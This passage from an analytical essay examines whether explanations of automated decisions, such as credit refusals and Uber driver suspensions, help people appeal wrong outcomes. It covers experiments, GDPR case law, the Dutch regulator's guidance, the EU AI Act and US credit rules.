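Discernment, the appeal rate for wrong refusals minus the rate for correct ones, is zero without an explanation, 35 percentage points with the informative letter and zero with the pacifying one. The researchers should also report both appeal rates. A letter that cut appeals to 10 per cent of correct refusals and 35 per cent of wrong ones would raise discernment to 25 points, yet fewer wrongly refused people would appeal than if the lender had given no explanation.

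In a laboratory version, each participant could get a file listing an income, a debt ratio and years in a job. The imaginary lender would refuse some people correctly and others because of a wrong figure or a misapplied rule. Participants would pay a small fee to appeal and earn money if they had been entitled to the loan. A real lender could run the experiment too, but independent reviewers would have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Otherwise, the results would miss people whom the letter had wrongly discouraged from appealing.

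*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which researchers asked 800 people to react to simulated credit refusals, some of which were sexist. The researchers measured how fair the refusal seemed, how far participants trusted it, and whether they criticised it or were willing to challenge it. Overall, 46 per cent wrote a critical comment and the rest wrote nothing.

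The study's counterfactual explanations mentioned only things that a person could change, which excluded gender. People therefore read the same explanation whether or not the refusal was sexist, and could not have used it to tell the difference. Before testing whether people can spot a wrong decision, researchers should check that the explanation contains something that would reveal it.

People also need facts to check an explanation against. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by whether people relied on an AI system. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values, such as "an income of 46 or more", increased reliance compared with no explanation, but only when people could see all the features. When the researchers hid key features, most people relied on the AI with or without an explanation. A refused applicant who cannot see her file may likewise defer to the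 lender because she has nothing to check its explanation against.

An applicant who spots a mistake still has to get it corrected. In Stewart's survey, good explanations hardly affected who won, but the cases had already reached a lawyer or regulator, so they cannot show whether a good explanation prompts people to complain.

### Who benefits

An explanation can help people on average and still help only some of them. Suppose the informative letter raises the share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal from 40 to 60 per cent. If half of these applicants are graduates, the rate might have risen to 80 per cent among graduates and stayed at 40 among everyone else. Popoola and Sheppard use the term epistemic fairness for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them. They report that no existing metric measures it. Giving every group explanations of the same quality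 would not be enough to achieve it, and they cite work suggesting that demographic minorities get worse explanations.

How much explanations help people depends partly on what they already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by whether they knew the answer to a problem at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. People who knew the answer could check the AI's solution without an explanation. Those who could not solve the problem did much better when they saw the AI's reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only its solution. This is encouraging, but it conflicts somewhat with the earlier experiment on medical diagnosis, in which explanations misled laypeople when the model was wrong. A loan applicant may be able to check a claim about her own debts immediately but have no way to judge a statistical claim about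 borrowers, so she may belong to both the first group and the last.

People are not reliable judges of whether they have understood an explanation. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied human resources managers, who are professional users, rather than applicants. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more likely to feel that explanations helped, but they understood less. If applicants are similar, a lender that asks them whether they understood its explanation will miss those who confidently misread it. Asking applicants how the lender would treat a slightly different application would be a better test.

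Applicants also differ in what they can do with good information. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), job seekers who found an AI system's feedback easier to act on also tended to rate it as fairer (a correlation of 0.67). The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 20 people, and the correlation does not show which rating influenced the other. Still, advice plausibly seems fairer to someone who can follow it. A letter recommending a two-year qualification would be useful to an applicant with savings but nearly useless to one who supports three children on a low wage.

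An institution could look for these gaps by calculating discernment separately by level of education, first language, and whether people had an adviser. If one group rarely challenged wrong decisions even after reading the letter, the institution would need to offer that group something else, such as a conversation with a caseworker or an automatic review.

### Whether explanations mainly serve the decision-maker

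Some critics think these explanations are best at pacifying the people who receive them. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) begins with why the law makes officials give reasons. An official who must write down her reasons takes more care and expects others to review her work, which should improve the decision. The reasons help the person affected prepare a challenge. Giving reasons also treats both the official and the person affected as people who can reason for themselves. Finally, reasons make decisions easier to accept, which strengthens the official's authority.

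Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that most of the benefits of giving reasons depend on the pressure it puts on a human decision-maker. As Peters also argued, a separate program that explains a model's output puts no such pressure on the model. They also doubt that these descriptions count as explanations in law, where explaining a decision often includes showing why it was right. The remaining effect is on authority, since a persuasive explanation makes even a wrong decision easier to accept, and language models make persuasive text easy to produce. They conclude that a right to explanation could in some cases do people more harm than good.

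The Dublin study gives this argument some support. Explanations lowered people's intention to appeal, and the researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to feeling respected. A court could produce that feeling with a courteous letter that left out the real reason. The court would benefit from such a letter, since people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*). But the Dublin study doesn't show that anyone gave up a good case, so it doesn't confirm the critics' fear.

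The best reply is that people still design the system. If the lender's staff know that every refusal letter must state what counted against the applicant, they may remove a feature they would be embarrassed to name, such as her postcode, before they use the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues themselves observe that expecting to have to give reasons can change an official's decision, and it can also change how people design a system. This works only if the lender has to give its real reasons and cannot pick the most flattering ones.

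An explanation can also include the justification that the critics find missing. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue, much as Vredenburgh does, that people need to know a system's purpose and the values that guide its use, as well as how it processes their data.

An explanation could help people appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that when a government agency uses AI to explain its decisions, the same system should tell claimants what further evidence would strengthen their case, what the deadlines are and which steps to take. This could particularly help people who cannot afford a lawyer. The proposal requires safeguards against explanations that do not give the actual reasons or are designed to discourage appeals. The paper adds that explanations written by officials can have the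 same faults.

This answers the claim that explanations must serve authority, but an agency would still be advising people on how to challenge its own decisions. If fewer appeals save it money, it has little reason to find out whether the people who gave up had good cases. Somebody outside the agency would have to require it to report separate appeal rates for correct and incorrect decisions, and to change its explanations if they discouraged people it had wrongly refused from appealing.

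## Whether institutions give usable reasons when the law demands them

A European directive of 1995 already entitled people to know the logic involved in automated decisions about them, and since the 1970s American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The record of these laws shows what people receive when institutions have to explain their decisions.

The main European law is now the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22 forbids organisations from making important decisions about people by automated means alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about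 such decisions, and Article 15 lets people ask about them. All three entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### The dispute over what the GDPR promised

Lawyers disagreed from the start about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final Article 22 left it out. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before it has decided anything, so they can require only a general description of the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it probably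 requires no more.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and so must help her use her other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that describing a system can be neatly separated from explaining a decision. If the lender gave the refused applicant its formula, she could enter her own figures and work out why she scored 22. A general description of a neural network would not let her do this, so the dispute mattered most for the systems that are hardest to explain.

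### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

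Dun & Bradstreet had supplied the assessment, and the phone company had refused the contract. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not argue that only the phone company had made a decision.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority and eventually won a final court decision that the credit agency had broken the GDPR by neither giving her meaningful information nor properly justifying its refusal. Inventa reports that the agency gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrets. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the agency had done enough, so CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its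 algorithm*, that court considered her entitled to a minimum list of information, but it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell.

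A letter meeting this standard might list the loan applicant's three recorded figures, state that debt lowers the score while income and years in a job raise it, and add that an income of 46 would have led to approval. The applicant could then see the debt ratio of 0.40 and object if it was wrong. The lender could still include its one-line formula, since the Court objected to an algorithm offered as the whole explanation.

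The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as grounds for refusing access. An organisation that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the organisation's interests against the person's. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the Austrian rule as section 4(6) of the country's Data Protection Act. A company can still keep part of its method from the applicant, but it no longer decides alone whether that is justified.

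CK and everyone else in the European Union gained a clearer entitlement, but what she gained for herself is less impressive. An Austrian federal court had ruled for her in October 2019, yet more than five years later judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her. The Court of Justice interprets European law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so its ruling did not itself give her an explanation or decide whether she was creditworthy. Even if she won completely in Vienna, she would get only the reasons for the refusal, and she would have to use them in a separate argument to obtain a contract.

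Cases like hers may help other people get explanations. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a court in Germany told SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual people's scores. The following August, judges in Berlin backed an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting them.

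### Whether the right works as a sedative

The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš thinks the Court weakened the right to an explanation while appearing to confirm it. In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), he argues that companies may use explanations to calm people without helping them contest a decision. The company chooses and writes the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding blame. Explanation methods can also produce conflicting accounts of the same model. Because the Court thought technical material unsuitable for lay people, outsiders may never get what they need to check the company's account. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not entitle people to an accurate one.

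That conclusion seems stronger than the ruling supports. A company that must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" breaks the law if it describes different ones. The Court also said that an algorithm alone is not a sufficient explanation, but that doesn't stop a judge or regulator from demanding it as evidence. Metikoš is right, though, that an accurate explanation and an inaccurate one can look the same to the person who receives it. CK could notice that a good score did not fit with a refusal, but if the agency had sent her a false but plausible explanation about her address, she probably could not have known it was false.

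Metikoš's complaint about delay is also persuasive. A company that claims a trade secret has to involve an authority or a court, and he says these are already overwhelmed with work under the GDPR. The company can therefore lose the argument about secrecy and still delay the explanation until it is useless. For example, someone who needs a phone contract this month will have found another operator or gone without before a judge has weighed the interests.

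A Finnish case shows how a good explanation can help someone challenge an automated decision. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a man asked why an automated system had rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. This gave him a specific complaint of discrimination, and Finland's discrimination tribunal later prohibited the lender's practice. The explanation was useful because it included facts he could not change, which most advice on getting a better decision would have left out.

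### The Uber drivers

Uber drivers had to go to court repeatedly when they used the same rights to find out why the company had removed them from its app. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In 2021, a district court accepted Uber's account that a team of employees had decided to deactivate the drivers for suspected fraud, which would put the decisions outside Article 22. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It was not convinced that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

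Six months later, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation it had been ordered to provide. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that the court ordered the company to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

A separate case began in France with Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019 and repeatedly asked for the data it held about him. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, he said that Uber either refused his requests or answered them only in part. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him without explanation. He suspected that an algorithm had made the decision and turned to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. In 2020, a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, lodged a complaint there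 on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) took over the investigation because Uber has a base in Amsterdam.

The AP issued its decision on 17 August 2026 and made it public four days later. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the fine as €824,990,000. The AP found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, all without human involvement. Fraud included taking a needless detour to raise the fare, or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the AP also found that Uber had broken Articles 13 and 14 by failing to tell drivers enough about these decisions. Drivers who didn't know that software had suspended them could not know that they had a right to ask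 for a human review.

Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute suspensions (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the system affected between 2018 and 2022. The AP has not published a total either.

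Uber's €825 million fine is large because the authorities calculate it from turnover. It is about 1.85 per cent of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, and the maximum is 4 per cent. Only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*). However, PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

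Uber has appealed, but *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by the law firm Mills & Reeve dated 4 November, mentions no ruling. Uber is also contesting two earlier AP fines, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. One likely issue in the new appeal is what counts as human review. According to Mondaq, the AP holds that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome. If the courts accept that someone who merely confirms the software's output has made the decision, companies could easily avoid Article 22.

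The fine does little for the drivers who complained, though it may change how companies use automated decisions, and the AP says Uber has stopped the practice. The money goes to the Dutch state, and the decision does not restore any accounts or explain why a particular driver lost his. Drivers who want compensation have to sue. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action, six years after the original complaint.

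### What a Dutch regulator thinks an explanation should contain

The AP has also tried to say in advance what organisations must tell people. It published 31 pages of draft guidance on 21 April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. According to the notice for a workshop it held that month, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the final guidance was due later in the year. The draft shows how one regulator reads the law, but it is not binding.

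Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the types of data they may use and how much each factor counts overall. On request, they should also give a specific explanation with the person's own data, the weight of each factor in that person's case, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the decision. They normally have one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex.

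This is much more than Vredenburgh asks for. The loan applicant could learn before she applied which factors count, and could check her own figures after the refusal.

The draft also warns against "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too vague. Its example of a bad letter tells an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The better version says that the lender rejected her application and that the amount she asked to borrow had the most influence. Anyone could understand that, but she would not know how much less to ask for, or whether asking for less would be enough. The most influential factor can also depend on whom the lender compares her with, as the loan applicant's SHAP values showed.

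The AP is stricter about complex models than many companies will like. It accepts LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals as partial help that organisations may need to supplement. It cites an interdisciplinary study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check the decision. It thinks no sufficient technique exists yet for the most opaque models, and it tells organisations to establish, before using such a model, whether they will be able to explain its decisions. A lender that could not explain them would have to choose a simpler model or have people make the decisions.

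The AP's draft rejects asking a language model to explain itself. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9, it may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This explains why the answer is right but not how the model arrived at it. According to PPC Land, the AP's reason is that a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Research on language models supports the AP's conclusion more than its reason, since models' explanations contain some information about their decisions but can omit a factor that changed the outcome.

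The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has also looked at online assessments for job applicants, where employers sometimes see more detailed results than the candidates do. The regulator considers it difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they cannot see. A clearly written letter would not solve this unless the employer also showed candidates the results.

### When a person makes the final decision

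Article 22 applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so a person loses its protection if an official genuinely considers the software's advice. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers many of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

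The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits and ending working relationships, so it would cover both the loan applicant and a driver in Ben Ali's position. The right does not apply to systems that run critical infrastructure, or where another EU law already provides it or other laws restrict it.

It is unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Commission originally proposed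 postponing the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. On that wording, the right has applied since August 2026 to a category with no definition in force. A lender could argue that nobody can rely on the right before December 2027, and an applicant would need a court to decide.

Metikoš hopes that judges will read Article 86 more generously than the GDPR, perhaps as requiring interpretable models for serious decisions. The text gives some support to this reading, because an institution that cannot understand its own system will struggle to describe the system's role clearly. But Article 86 requires the "main elements" of the decision, and a lender could claim that a short letter naming income and debt is enough.

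In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then decide by software alone even where a person could have made the same decision. According to the Staten-Generaal (2026), experts consulted by the Dutch parliament objected that such legislation should make only technical changes, and that the changes to the safeguards for automated decisions went further.

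### Credit refusals in the United States

Under American credit law, a lender has the same duty to give reasons whether a loan officer, a neural network or both made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender may not just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

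The law requires less detail than the Dutch draft. The official sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender might truthfully tell the loan applicant that it refused her because of her length of employment, but she would not learn the recorded debt ratio, the threshold or how many more years she needed.

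The official commentary to Regulation B also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, she loses most points for her years in the job. Suppose those who only just passed average an income of 44, a debt ratio of 0.40 and 3 years in the job, which gives a score of 32. The result changes:

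| Factor | Points below all applicants | Points below those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 |
| Debt ratio | 6 | 0 |
| Years in job | 16 | 4 |

Two lenders using the same formula could lawfully give a rejected applicant different main reasons, one citing her years in the job and the other her income. The second lender's method is more useful if she plans to reapply, because it compares her with people who got a loan. But neither lender has to state the comparison in its letter, so she might put off changing jobs when a raise would have helped her more.

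In 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, stated that a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it does not reflect what they relied on. For example, a lender that refused someone because of purchases on her bank statement could not give only a vague phrase about her spending. The CFPB withdrew both guidance documents in May 2025, along with dozens of others.

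The duty remains after the withdrawal because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender that cannot say why its model refused someone is still breaking the law. However, it may now be less sure how precise a reason has to be, and it may expect less scrutiny from the regulator.

If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant the name of the agency, a free copy of the report and a way to dispute mistakes. This is much closer to the evidence she would need to get the decision reversed. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help, and about a quarter found at least one error that might matter. For about 5 per cent of all participants, corrections raised their credit score enough that they might get cheaper loans. The study shows that people can find real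 mistakes when they see their records, but not how many would have found them alone, from a notice that named two or three factors.

### Colorado and the United Kingdom

Colorado tried to extend such duties beyond credit. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and to let them correct their data and appeal to a person where feasible. The state delayed that law, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, letting them correct their data and providing human review. It drops much of the earlier requirement that companies manage the risk of discrimination in advance. It therefore relies more on people to notice problems in their own cases, which is hard when a fault only appears across thousands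 of decisions.

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the GDPR with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies base many automated decisions on their legitimate interests. EU law does not allow this. Mills & Reeve explain that companies must still tell people about such a decision and let them contest it and obtain a human review. These safeguards depend on companies recognising that they are making automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making them without telling candidates enough.

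### Counting appeals and reversals

Court cases are a poor sample of how these laws work, because they come from people who were unusually persistent or had help. A regulator would need figures from ordinary decisions: how many people an institution refused automatically, how many asked for an explanation and how long they waited, how many challenged the refusal, and how many won. It would also need independent reviewers to reassess a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones.

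Without that sample, the reversal rate can mislead. Suppose two lenders each refuse 10,000 people, and every reversal is justified:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, estimated by reviewers | 1,000 | 500 |
| Challenges | 200 | 2,000 |
| Reversals | 100 | 400 |
| Share of challenges that succeed | 50% | 20% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 10% | 80% |

The first lender leaves 900 wrongly refused people with nothing, compared with 100 at the second lender, even though it seems more willing to admit mistakes because it reverses half of the refusals that people challenge. Only the last row shows whether the right protects people, and no institution can calculate it from its complaints alone.

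Some laws already require companies to report part of this information. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms report how many complaints they receive about removed posts and suspended accounts, and how many decisions they reverse. Most American mortgage lenders have to tell the government why they refused each application, but not whether the refusal was later overturned. Regulators could ask lenders, employers and work platforms to report both the reasons for their decisions and whether those decisions were overturned.

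Colorado's law offers a chance to test whether requiring explanations and human review helps people who are wrongly rejected. From 2027, some companies will use the same software in Colorado and in neighbouring states where the law requires less of them. If wrongly rejected people in Colorado then get decisions corrected more often than similar people across the border, and this gap did not exist before, the new duties are probably helping. The comparison would not separate the effect of explanations from that of human review unless some companies introduced one before the other.

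Such figures would also have to include people who never use their rights. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. An institution may therefore receive few challenges because its system is accurate or because applicants don't know they can object.
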